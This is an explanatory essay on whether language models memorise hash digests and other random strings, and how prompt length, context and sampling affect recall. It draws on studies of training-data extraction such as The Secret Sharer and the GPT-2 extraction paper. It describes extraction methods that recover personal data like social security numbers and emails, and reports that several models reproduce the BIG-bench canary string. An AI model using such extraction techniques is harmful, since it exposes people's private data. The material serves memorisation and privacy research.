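# Prompt-dependence of what language models know: can memorised facts such as hash preimages be recovered by completion?

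## What would it mean for a language model to know a hash preimage?

A language model's knowledge is prompt-dependent when the model produces a fact after one piece of text but not after another. A model may answer a direct question wrongly, yet state the same fact correctly when given the opening of a page where it appeared. This makes it hard to say what the model knows. The problem is easiest to study with facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as a stranger's telephone number, because a correct answer must then have come from the training data or the prompt.

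Hash preimages are a particularly clean case because, unlike most facts that people ask chatbots about, they are hard to find but easy to check. A hash function turns any text into a short string that looks random, and the preimage is the text that went in. Any computer can quickly compute the hash of a text, but recovering the text from its hash is generally infeasible.

### Next-token prediction

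Language models read and write text in tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) defines the task as follows. Given the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities should approximate the real ones in its training text. The loss measures how well the model does this. At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on a document is the sum over all positions. Multiplying the same probabilities together gives the probability of the whole document, so lowering the loss on the training documents is the same as making them more probable.

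A language model has to memorise the spelling of words, as *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) points out, and it also memorises many small facts. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city.

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation, the completion. Whether it can produce a particular string depends on both the prompt and the decoding method, which uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should lead to the same completion. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A completion with a probability of 1% will turn up about once in a hundred samples, but never under greedy decoding if something else is likelier. Random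 draws can still be very repetitive. *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reports that 50 requests to Anthropic's Claude for a password yielded only 30 different ones, with one sixteen-character string appearing 18 times.

### Digests, preimages and the word "password"

*Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022) repeats the textbook definition, in which a hash function is easy to compute and maps inputs of any finite size to outputs of one fixed size, called digests. A cryptographic hash function must also have preimage resistance, meaning that it is infeasible to find any input that produces a given digest.

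Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Its digest is 128 bits long, usually written as 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes how it works. The function pads the message and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It keeps a running state of four 32-bit numbers, which start at fixed values, and puts each block through 64 rounds. Each round mixes three of the four numbers together, adds the remaining number, a piece of the message and a constant, rotates the bits of the sum, and adds the result back into the state. The next round starts from the updated state. A small change to the message scrambles the whole digest, so the digest of a similar message, such as "passwore", is no help in finding the digest of "password".

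The MD5 digest of "password" is 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99. Strictly speaking, "password" is only one of its preimages, since there are infinitely many possible texts and only 2¹²⁸ digests. In ordinary usage, "the preimage" means the text that somebody actually hashed. Cryptographers gave up on MD5 for security long ago because it has become easy to make two documents with the same digest, but finding a text that matches a given digest is a different problem.

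Suppose a model's training text includes a list of common passwords, and the list contains the line `password:5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99`. Here are four ways to try to recover the fact that line records.

| Name | Prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage question | `Which text has the MD5 digest 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99?` | `password` |
| Digest question | `What is the MD5 digest of "password"?` | `5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` |
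| Short prefix | `password:` | `5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` |
| Long prefix | `password:5f4dcc3b` | `5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` |

All four concern the same pair, but they are different tasks. Only the preimage question goes from digest to plaintext, which reverses their order in the line, and order matters a good deal. The short prefix matches the start of the line exactly, but it is a poor cue because the word "password" and a colon also appear in front of login boxes and in settings files. Adding eight characters of the digest removes most of that ambiguity and still leaves 24 characters that no one could guess.

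The correct preimage, "password", is also weaker evidence of knowledge than the correct digest, 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99. A model with no memory of the digest might still guess "password" when asked for the preimage, because it is such a popular password, but it would not produce the digest by luck.

### Inverting, guessing and remembering

A model could produce a preimage by inverting the hash function, by guessing inputs and hashing them, or by recalling a published input-hash pair.

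Inverting these hash functions would be a cryptographic discovery, because the published attacks that a computer could finish in practice still reach only shortened versions of them. The 2022 study of cube-and-conquer, a way of splitting up a hard search, dealt with shortened MD4 and MD5. SHA-256, a newer function with a 256-bit digest, also has 64 rounds, and *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reaches 20 of them. One of its demonstrations takes the ordinary SHA-256 digest of "hello" and finds a different input that the 20-step version maps to that digest, 55 bytes of binary noise starting 3a11bd11. Even a working inversion may therefore produce a preimage that nobody ever typed, whereas a model that answers "password" has given the input that was originally hashed.

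Guessing works well against weak passwords. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that because MD5 and the related SHA-1 always give the same digest for the same input, an attacker can build tables for common inputs in advance. A language model might contribute better guesses. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested this with TinyLLaMA, Falcon-RW-1B and Flan-T5, giving each model an invented user's name, birthdate and hobbies and comparing its guesses with the user's password, both as plain text and as SHA-256 digests. None of the models scored above 1.5% with ten guesses. They are tiny by today's standards and a stronger model would probably do better, but it would do so by knowing more about people, since the digest can only be used to check a complete guess.

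The remaining method is memory, and the nearest comparison is a search engine. *Google as a password cracker*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a case that involves all the methods. An attacker had broken into the blog and created an account, and one of the bloggers wanted to know its password. WordPress, the software behind the site, stored only the password's MD5 digest, which he could not invert. He hashed every word in a dictionary, tried adding numbers, then switched to a Russian dictionary because the attacker's code contained comments in Russian, but nothing matched. He then searched Google for the digest and found a genealogy page for the surname Anthony and a house advert signed by an Anthony. He hashed "Anthony" and got the same digest, so that was the password. Both pages had the digest in their web addresses, since programmers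 often use the digest of a name as a file name. Google could therefore find preimages for strings that people had hashed before.

A model trained on the web is in a similar position, and the digest of "password" is about as favourable a case as one could pick, since a Google search for it has returned more than 21,000 results. But a search index holds the actual pages and finds a digest wherever it appears, whether the plaintext comes before or after it. If no page contains the digest, the search returns nothing. A model has only what training left in its weights, and it will normally write a plausible word whether or not the pair was in its training data. One line of code can show that the word is wrong, but not whether the model never stored the pair or the prompt failed to bring it out.

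### Yudkowsky's pairs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, brought hash preimages into arguments about language models in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, in answer to people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The author of the list only had to multiply the primes, but anyone predicting them from the product must factor it.

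Yudkowsky's second example was a list of pairs, each giving a hash digest followed by its plaintext. Whoever made the list chose each plaintext first and then hashed it, but predicting the plaintext from the digest means breaking the hash function. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN could succeed by picking its own plaintext and hashing it, whereas a predictor has to name the plaintext that the list's author picked.

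Mazor and colleagues have since proved a related formal result. It assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under this assumption, every efficient next-token predictor does badly on a certain kind of text, even though one program can easily generate the text and another can compress it as tightly as information theory allows. The predictor's excess loss grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Yudkowsky's list illustrates why. A compressor can discard the digests and recompute them from the plaintexts. A predictor working from left to right incurs loss on the digest, because it has no plaintext to hash yet, and then again on the plaintext.

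One commenter on the essay considered how a model would write such a list itself. The model could feasibly choose a phrase internally, hash it, write the digest, then write the phrase. The commenter predicted that a GPT would instead write a random digest followed by unrelated text, because training selects against the feasible method. A simple calculation supports this. A hexadecimal character has sixteen possible values, so a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 4 bits per character. Suppose the model instead chooses a phrase and puts 90% on the first character of its digest, with the rest spread evenly over the other fifteen values. The real document almost certainly contains a different phrase, so the favoured character is right one time in sixteen, and the average loss on that character rises to about 6.8 bits.

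Another commenter objected that a model with some skill at guessing the phrase would still gain a little, for example by raising the chance of a correct digest from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. The reply was that training would swamp such a small advantage, at least for phrases that are hard to guess. The commenter settled on the narrower claim that left-to-right prediction is at a disadvantage when the next item is hard to compute from the last one and the reverse is easy.

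Another commenter disputed the essay's larger argument, writing that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what the loss function would reward. The commenter pointed out that people try to predict lottery numbers without getting good at it, and argued that a mind with limited resources would not use them on strings whose origin is too hard to reconstruct. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea of a ceiling at human ability, and the commenter agreed that there was no such ceiling. The commenter seems to be right about hashes, since rewarding a model for inverting MD5 does not make MD5 invertible.

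Both sides were discussing pairs that were not in the model's training data. If a pair occurs in thousands of training documents, the model can easily lower its loss by memorising the pair. The difficulty of inverting MD5 is then irrelevant, as it was for Google.

### Can a model compute the digest instead?

Commenters in the same 2023 discussions remarked that, when asked to hash a word, a GPT would return a string that had the right length and characters but was otherwise nonsense. They were describing models of GPT-4's time, and the remark is now dated.

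The main difficulty in computing MD5 is the number of steps. Pai and Xian split it into 196 dependent steps, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 196 right only about 14% of the time. The operations themselves are simpler. Each round needs four additions of numbers up to about 4.3 billion, plus some shuffling of bits, and sums of that size are no longer much of an obstacle. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) found in May that no model could multiply nine-digit numbers without tools, but its later update found newer models with perfect scores on the whole test.

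Pai and Xian tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. At first, exact tools did the arithmetic, while the model chose the calls and copied the four numbers from each call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, 21 of them correct, and another 71 produced none. On a second provider's servers, the model almost never finished. The most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In several failed runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48. Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with more copies of the model, taking a majority vote over three attempts at each operation, and the copies could still compute a correct digest. The success rate fell sharply when the model could not see its earlier reasoning.

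This is a 2025 model running inside a program that cuts the work into small pieces for it, so the result does not show that a model can do the same alone in one long answer. But the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, and a correct digest after long thinking (the text that a model generates before its final answer) should no longer be surprising. This changes what the four prompts can show, because a model with room to think might calculate the digest without remembering the pair, or find the preimage by guessing "password" and computing its digest to check. If the model must start its answer at once, a correct digest almost certainly comes from memory, because the first character of an MD5 digest depends on some sixty successive rounds and the model has only a single pass through its layers to produce it. Pai and Xian avoided famous inputs such as "abc" because a model may have memorised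 their digests.

The closest thing to a test of that memory is part of a benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether models can tell when they need a tool. The easy hash tasks require the MD5 or SHA-1 digest of a well-known string such as "hello". The medium ones use phrases that are less likely to be in memory, such as "machine learning", and the hard ones use invented hash functions that no model can have seen. Sun and colleagues group these tasks with questions like the capital of France, under the heading "Do I know this?", and treat the digest of "hello" as something to remember. Across all 18 kinds of task in the benchmark, six models of between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters solved an average of 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones without tools. There is no separate score for hashes.

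The hash tasks also all run from plaintext to digest. No published test appears to have asked a language model for a preimage, even for the most famous digests on the web. We therefore have to infer whether a model can recall the plaintext behind 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99 from evidence on similar strings. The closest evidence concerns digests without their plaintexts. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, had a detectably lower loss on real MD5 and SHA digests from its training text than on random strings of the same form, and reliably so once a digest had occurred about 90 times.

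## Can a model complete a random string that it saw in training?

BLOOM had a lower loss on real digests than on random strings, but it may still be unable to write out a digest. A model could make the correct 32 characters a thousand times more probable and still almost never produce them. Most of the evidence on whether models can produce such strings comes from identifiers, invented numbers and web addresses. These are good substitutes for digests because a model cannot guess them from the surrounding text.

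### Planted strings

A canary is a random string that someone puts in training data so they can look for it later. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news. They then trained a small network, with about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the text one character at a time. When the prompt included the first two to four digits, the network completed the rest of the number. Even greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next character, completed it after "My social security number is 078-".

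In another experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". After "The random number is", the most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. Yet of the billion possible sentences of this form, the planted one was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. The network had memorised the number, although the obvious prompt would not have revealed it.

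Carlini and colleagues turned this ranking into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

|R| is the number of strings that might have been planted, and the rank is the canary's position when all of them are in order from most to least probable. There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. The planted number had rank 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so its exposure was 29.9, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Somebody trying the numbers in the network's order would then have needed 1,000 guesses, against an average of 500 million without the network. A number that the network had never seen would come about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1. As Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out, a score of about 1 therefore means that the model has memorised nothing.

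Longer secrets need a higher exposure score to be recovered. Carlini and colleagues also trained networks on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real social security and credit card numbers, and recovered three of the ten they looked for. One was a nine-digit social security number with an estimated exposure of 32. They could not recover a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because credit card numbers are longer and have far more possible values.

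An MD5 digest has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so its exposure can be as high as 128. That is too many strings to rank, so a tester would have to compare the digest with a random sample. With a sample of 1,000 digests, the score cannot exceed about 10, even if the model has memorised the digest perfectly. A true exposure of 10 is low. Carlini and colleagues measured that score in Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails, after inserting a canary 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. The canary was about a thousand times as probable as a random phrase of the same kind, but their search still did not come close to recovering it. BLOOM's lower loss on real digests could easily be an effect of this size.

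Whether a model remembers a canary depends on more than the number of copies in its training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite badly written emails. The correct rewrite always ended with the sender's four-digit code. When the original email also showed the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it without seeing it in the email, even after a great many repetitions in training. The models did memorise the code when the original email did not show it and they had to produce it from the rest of the message.

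Other canaries in the data also made a difference. In a mixture where some canaries occurred up to 64 times, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, showed signs of remembering those that occurred only twice, and greedy decoding produced many of those that occurred four times. When every canary occurred twice, the signs vanished. Timing mattered too, since a few copies very late in training could leave a stronger trace than many copies earlier on. These models had already finished their general training, so the numbers may not carry over to strings that a model meets on the web.

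### What came out of GPT-2

*The Secret Sharer* mostly dealt with small networks and planted strings. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* looked for strings that had ended up by accident in the training data of a real model, GPT-2. That data was 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, and training went through it about 12 times. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages, but a string could still occur many times on one page.

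The researchers had no list of strings to look for, so they generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, some from an empty prompt and others from the first few words of a web page. To pick out the ones GPT-2 had memorised, they looked for passages that were much more probable than another measure would suggest, such as the probability under a smaller version of GPT-2 or how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. If only the largest model gives a passage high probability, it has probably memorised that passage. High probability alone was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you."

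They selected 1,800 candidates this way, searched for them on Google, had OpenAI check them against the training data, and confirmed 604 as memorised. Most were texts such as news stories, log files and software licences, but 35 contained high-entropy strings. These strings included UUIDs, which are 128-bit identifiers that programs generate to be unique, and git commit hashes, which are SHA-1 digests that label saved versions of code. GPT-2 could therefore write out at least some real digests from memory, although the preimage of a commit hash is the record of a code change rather than a word someone might ask about.

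The study lists nine random strings of 10 to 87 characters. Each appeared in only one training document, between 10 and 311 times. One had 32 characters, the same length as an MD5 digest, and appeared 64 times. The longest appeared only 10 times, but training went through the data about 12 times, so even that string came up about 120 times.

These results show that GPT-2 had memorised some random strings, but not what fraction of them. The 604 confirmed passages are a minimum, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the 600,000. The study had a better test of the chance of recovering a particular string.

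One page in the training data, from the text-sharing site Pastebin, contained a long list of links to Reddit discussions. Some links occurred once and others hundreds of times. Each link had the same beginning, then a six-character ID, then words from the discussion's title. The researchers gave GPT-2 everything up to the ID, sampled 10,000 continuations, and counted a link as memorised if it appeared in full among them. When a link did not appear, they made the task easier by adding the ID to the prompt and using beam search, a decoding method that keeps several promising continuations at each step.

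The test used three sizes of GPT-2. In the table, "yes" means the model produced the link from the shared beginning, and "with ID" means it produced the link only in the easier task.

| Occurrences of the link | 1.5 billion parameters | 345 million parameters | 117 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with ID |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with ID | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
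| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 | yes | with ID | no |
| 51 | yes | with ID | no |
| 35 | yes | with ID | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 | no | no | no |
| 17 | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The largest model produced every listed link that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest produced only the most common link, and only when given the ID. Repetition and model size clearly both help, but the medium model's results did not strictly follow the number of occurrences. It failed to produce a link that occurred 72 times even when given the ID, but produced one that occurred 56 times without needing it.

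A "with ID" is also much weaker evidence about digests than a "yes", because the ID is the random part of the link, and once the prompt contains it, the model only has to produce a title in English. A "no" is also inconclusive. The same study got hundreds more digits of pi from GPT-2 by rewording the prompt, so a better prompt might have got the model to complete the rarer links.

The figure of 33 does not establish a general threshold. Over 12 passes through the data, 33 occurrences come to about 400 in total, but many of them may have contributed little to memorisation. GPT-2 could process about a thousand tokens at once, so when the same link appeared twice in quick succession, it could copy the second from the first. The results of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a string that it can copy.

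### Learning a random string by repetition

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, studied how a model's recall of a random string changes between first exposure and perfect recall. They trained several open models on strings of up to 1,024 random letters, repeating each string up to 100 times, and measured how often the model's most probable next letter was correct.

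Learning happened in two stages. At first the models learned only which letters the string used, and guessed among them. The billion-parameter Pythia-1B was stuck at this level after about 8 repetitions. It then began to learn which letter belonged in each position, in no particular order, and its accuracy rose towards 100%. With a 26-letter alphabet, it took 29 repetitions to reach 99%. A model in the first stage would write a plausible but incorrect hexadecimal digest, which is how commenters described GPT's attempts at hashing in 2023.

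The more random strings were easier to memorise. Strings made from 13 or 26 different letters reached full accuracy first, while Pythia-1B had not finished learning strings made from two or four letters after 100 repetitions. This is possibly because a short run of letters is a better cue to the next letter when the alphabet is large. In a string of 1,024 letters made from only two different letters, any particular run of four will occur about 64 times, with different letters after it. With 26 letters, a run of four will hardly ever occur twice. Speicher and colleagues found this explanation incomplete, because making short runs more informative did not by itself make a string easier to learn. Still, a digest uses 16 different characters, so it should be among the easier strings.

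Once a model had memorised a string well, it needed only a small part of the text before a letter to predict that letter, often less than a tenth of the string's length. It could still do so when the rest of that text was replaced with other random letters from the same alphabet, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the rest was removed.

Larger models learned faster. Learning was slower when ordinary text surrounded the random strings, but it followed the same two stages. Models forgot old strings as they learned new ones, but they got better at learning. After 15 other strings, Pythia-1B needed 8 repetitions to learn a new one instead of 29.

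The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well a model can write out a string by itself, because the test always supplied the correct preceding letters, even if the model had just got one wrong. Without that help, a model that gets each of a digest's 32 characters right 99% of the time will get the whole digest right only about 72% of the time. Few strings on the web occur dozens of times in a row, so these experiments are also better evidence of how memorisation happens than of how many copies it takes.

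### How many digests would fit?

Perhaps models lack the capacity to store random strings. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models with GPT-2's design on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model's loss on a sequence is 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604. The researchers added up the memorised bits over all the sequences. As they trained on more data, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

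An MD5 digest is 128 bits, so at this rate it takes up about 36 parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold 225 million digests if it held nothing else.

Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) mentions an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in very small models that learned random labels. Even at the lowest figure, the 8-billion-parameter model would have room for 50 million digests, so one famous digest would easily fit.

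But storing the digest uses capacity that the model also needs for the rest of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent 8-billion-parameter model whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes. Learning grammar and common facts, which help on millions of pages, reduces the model's loss much more than storing a string that occurs on one page.

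Morris and colleagues saw this when they switched from random tokens to real text. They removed all duplicates, gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage, and checked whether it could complete the passage exactly. Models trained on very little data could complete every passage. As the data grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes were passages that a good model could predict without memorising them. A digest can't be predicted that way, so the success rate for digests that occurred once should have been close to zero. But this rate is an average, and the GPT-2 study found its strings by looking for exceptions.

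### Newer models

Today's models are far larger than GPT-2, which makes memorisation easier, but their training data has grown too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of more data with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They inserted book passages, test questions and invented biographies, many of which included a UUID, into the training data up to 256 times. Some models trained on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger dataset, so a string's share of the data matters more than the number of copies. In a further experiment, the smaller models could forget a text that appeared early in training and was not repeated later.

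GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text are roughly 10 billion tokens. A typical amount for a large model in 2024 was 15 trillion, so a string that occurred 33 times in GPT-2's data would have to occur about 50,000 times to make up the same share. Recovering a digest may not require that many occurrences, because the new models are larger and there is evidence that they need far fewer.

The evidence comes from a string that was never supposed to be in language models' training data. BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models, includes a unique hexadecimal string, called a canary, in its files so that AI companies can recognise them and leave them out of training. A model that has never seen the string has no realistic chance of guessing it.

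Several models can nevertheless reproduce it. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can, as can GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as an assistant. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3 Pro could do so reliably. A follow-up post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce it. These models are about a year old or more, but they are much closer to current models than GPT-2 is.

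The companies may have trained on the string for different reasons. According to the follow-up post, a Google employee confirmed that the company looks for the text of the test questions rather than filtering out pages with canary strings. The post has no explanation for how the string got into Claude's training data, since Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter out such pages.

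A model that reproduces the string without a search tool must have seen it, but may not have seen the tests, because people also quoted the string in blog posts and other benchmarks included it in their own canaries. GPT-4-base seemed to have memorised some of the tests, since it recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks that somebody tried.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the string occurs in the training data. It probably occurs far fewer than 50,000 times, since few people have a reason to write it down. If so, a large model can memorise 32 hexadecimal characters from a much smaller share of its data than GPT-2 needed.

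### One page or thousands

Models are more likely to have memorised the digest of "password" than the BIG-bench canary, because no one has tried to keep the digest out of training data and it appears on thousands of pages about programming and security. A large recent model has most likely memorised it, and should be able to complete it once the prompt contains the first eight characters.

The number of pages that contain a digest can be misleading, though, because AI companies usually remove duplicates from their training data. This reduces memorisation, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note from earlier work. If a thousand sites host the same list of common passwords, a company may keep only one copy, but it would keep most of a thousand different tutorials that each mention the digest, because removing duplicate pages does not remove a short string that different pages share. The digest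 of "password" occurs in many kinds of text, so it should lose relatively few of its occurrences, while the digest of a less common password, which appears mainly in copies of the same few lists, could lose nearly all of them.

A model is unlikely to complete a digest that appears only once, on one page. A large model will probably see it once among trillions of training tokens, and may forget it as training continues. The small network in *The Secret Sharer* memorised a number from a single sentence, but it trained on only 5 megabytes of text and saw the sentence again on every pass. A model is more likely to complete a digest that appears hundreds of times on one page, as the strings from GPT-2 show.

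## How much text must the prompt supply?

A model may fail to produce a string it has memorised because the prompt supplies too little context. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* reports an example in which GPT-2 was prompted for the digits of pi. Greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits correctly after "3.14159", 799 after "pi is 3.14159", and 824 after "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159". A form of beam search produced 500 digits from "3.14159" alone, still fewer than greedy decoding produced when the prompt included "pi is". Those two words contain no information about the digits, so GPT-2 must have memorised hundreds of digits even though greedy decoding from the shortest prompt produced only 25.

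The same study found 273 of its memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with text from web pages. GPT-2 could not reliably reproduce any of them from the same short prompt, but it could reproduce nearly all of them, with high probability, from the full text preceding the memorised part.

### Longer prefixes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how recall improves as the prefix gets longer. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, because its training data is public. They took passages of up to 500 tokens from that data, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly. A string is discoverable if a model can produce it from its true prefix.

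The researchers chose 1,000 passages of each length at each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies, because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated passages. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so the shorter test missed much of what the model had memorised. A tenfold increase in model size raised the completion rate by 19 percentage points, and each doubling of the number of copies raised it by a roughly constant amount.

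Some of these passages may have been easy to predict without memorising them. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The percentages are high because the sample contained so much repeated text. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only 7% of passages even with 950 tokens of context. The models are old and small, so the trends matter more than the figures.

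A model can also recall the wrong document. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the model's completions matched the expected text, but 32.6% appeared after the same prefix somewhere in the training data. So the model often recalled a real continuation other than the one the researchers were checking for. The short prefix `password:` is an extreme case of this problem.

Telephone numbers resemble hash digests more than ordinary prose does. *PII-Compass* (2024) found that a model recovered many more of them when the true prefix grew from 10 to 25 tokens, but improved little beyond 100. The model recovered less than 0.15% of the numbers from prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, such as "the phone number of" followed by a name.

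A longer prefix does not always help. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) tracked individual strings as the prefix grew from 10 to 50 tokens. About 18% of named entities (such as people and places) and about 4% of longer sequences became harder to extract. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) tested 100,000 training passages on the open Pythia models with prompts of up to 500 tokens. Trying every length recovered more passages than using 500 tokens alone, so some passages could be extracted only with a shorter prompt.

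A very short prefix may be enough to recover a string that the model has seen sufficiently often. In *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), models showed substantial memorisation from prefixes of only two tokens after two passes of further training on the same data.

We can calculate how many characters it takes to tell one digest from another. Suppose a model has memorised 50 million digests, about as many as an 8-billion-parameter model could hold on the lowest estimate of capacity. Four hexadecimal characters have 65,536 possible values, so about 760 of the digests would begin with any given four. Eight characters have 4.3 billion possible values. The digest of "password" begins with 5f4dcc3b, and the chance that another of the memorised digests does too is only about 1%. Eight characters therefore identify this digest almost uniquely, although the model may need more to recall it.

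Another option is to lengthen the prompt without supplying any of the digest. In a list of common passwords, the line for "password" probably follows lines for others, such as "123456". A prompt could include those lines and then stop at `password:`. The added context might help, as mentioning e helped GPT-2 a little with pi. The model would have to produce all 32 characters, so a correct answer would be even stronger evidence of memory than a correct completion of the last 24.

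### Other text in the prompt

Most prompts also contain text unrelated to the training document, such as instructions or search results. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested the effect of such text on three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 passages from web pages and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens after a prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens. They tested each prefix alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one.

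A passage counted as exposed if the natural logarithm of its probability was above −16. This low threshold corresponds to about one chance in nine million, or an average probability of 61% per token over the 32 tokens.

Putting a document before the prefix made little difference to which passages were exposed when the prefix was long, but more when it was short. Nearly all the passages it affected were close to the threshold, and it pushed more of them below the threshold than above it. However, some passages were exposed only when a document came first, and some of those only when the document was irrelevant.

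*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found a stronger effect. Short prefixes worked best at the start of the context window (the text a model can process at once), and recall dropped sharply when the same prefix came later. A test of whether a model can complete a digest should therefore put the prefix first if possible, with no instructions before it.

More and colleagues found that recall fell severely when they masked or removed a few random tokens within the prompt. Adding random characters before the prompt did less harm and brought out a few new passages. A mistyped character in the hash prefix 5f4dcc3b would therefore probably matter more than an irrelevant sentence before it.

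### Trying more than once

Most of these tests used greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single chance, whereas a tester who samples can keep trying. If one sample succeeds with probability p, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p that one sample is correct is 0.01, 100 samples give about a 63% chance of at least one success and 459 give 99%. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) based a measure of memorisation on this calculation in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The tester chooses a number of samples and a required chance of success, and a string counts as extractable if that many samples from its true prefix would reach that chance. The tester can calculate p without drawing any samples by multiplying together the model's probabilities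 for the correct tokens.

Suppose a model has to complete the last 24 characters of a digest, and each character is a token. If it gives every correct character a probability of 90%, greedy decoding gets the whole digest right, but a random sample does so only about 8% of the time, because 0.9²⁴ is about 0.08. Suppose instead that it gives the correct character 99% at 23 positions, but at the remaining position gives the correct character 40% and a wrong one 50%. Greedy decoding will then fail every time, while about 32% of random samples will be correct.

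Hayes and colleagues found a case in which Pythia-12B, under greedy decoding, matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. It ranked the correct next token second, and everything after that was wrong. With sampling, it produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of them from Pythia-2.8B, while sampling enough times recovered 9.04%. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. With only a few attempts, however, sampling recovers fewer emails than greedy decoding. Recovering as many as greedy decoding, with 99.9% certainty, took more than 169 samples per email from Pythia-2.8B.

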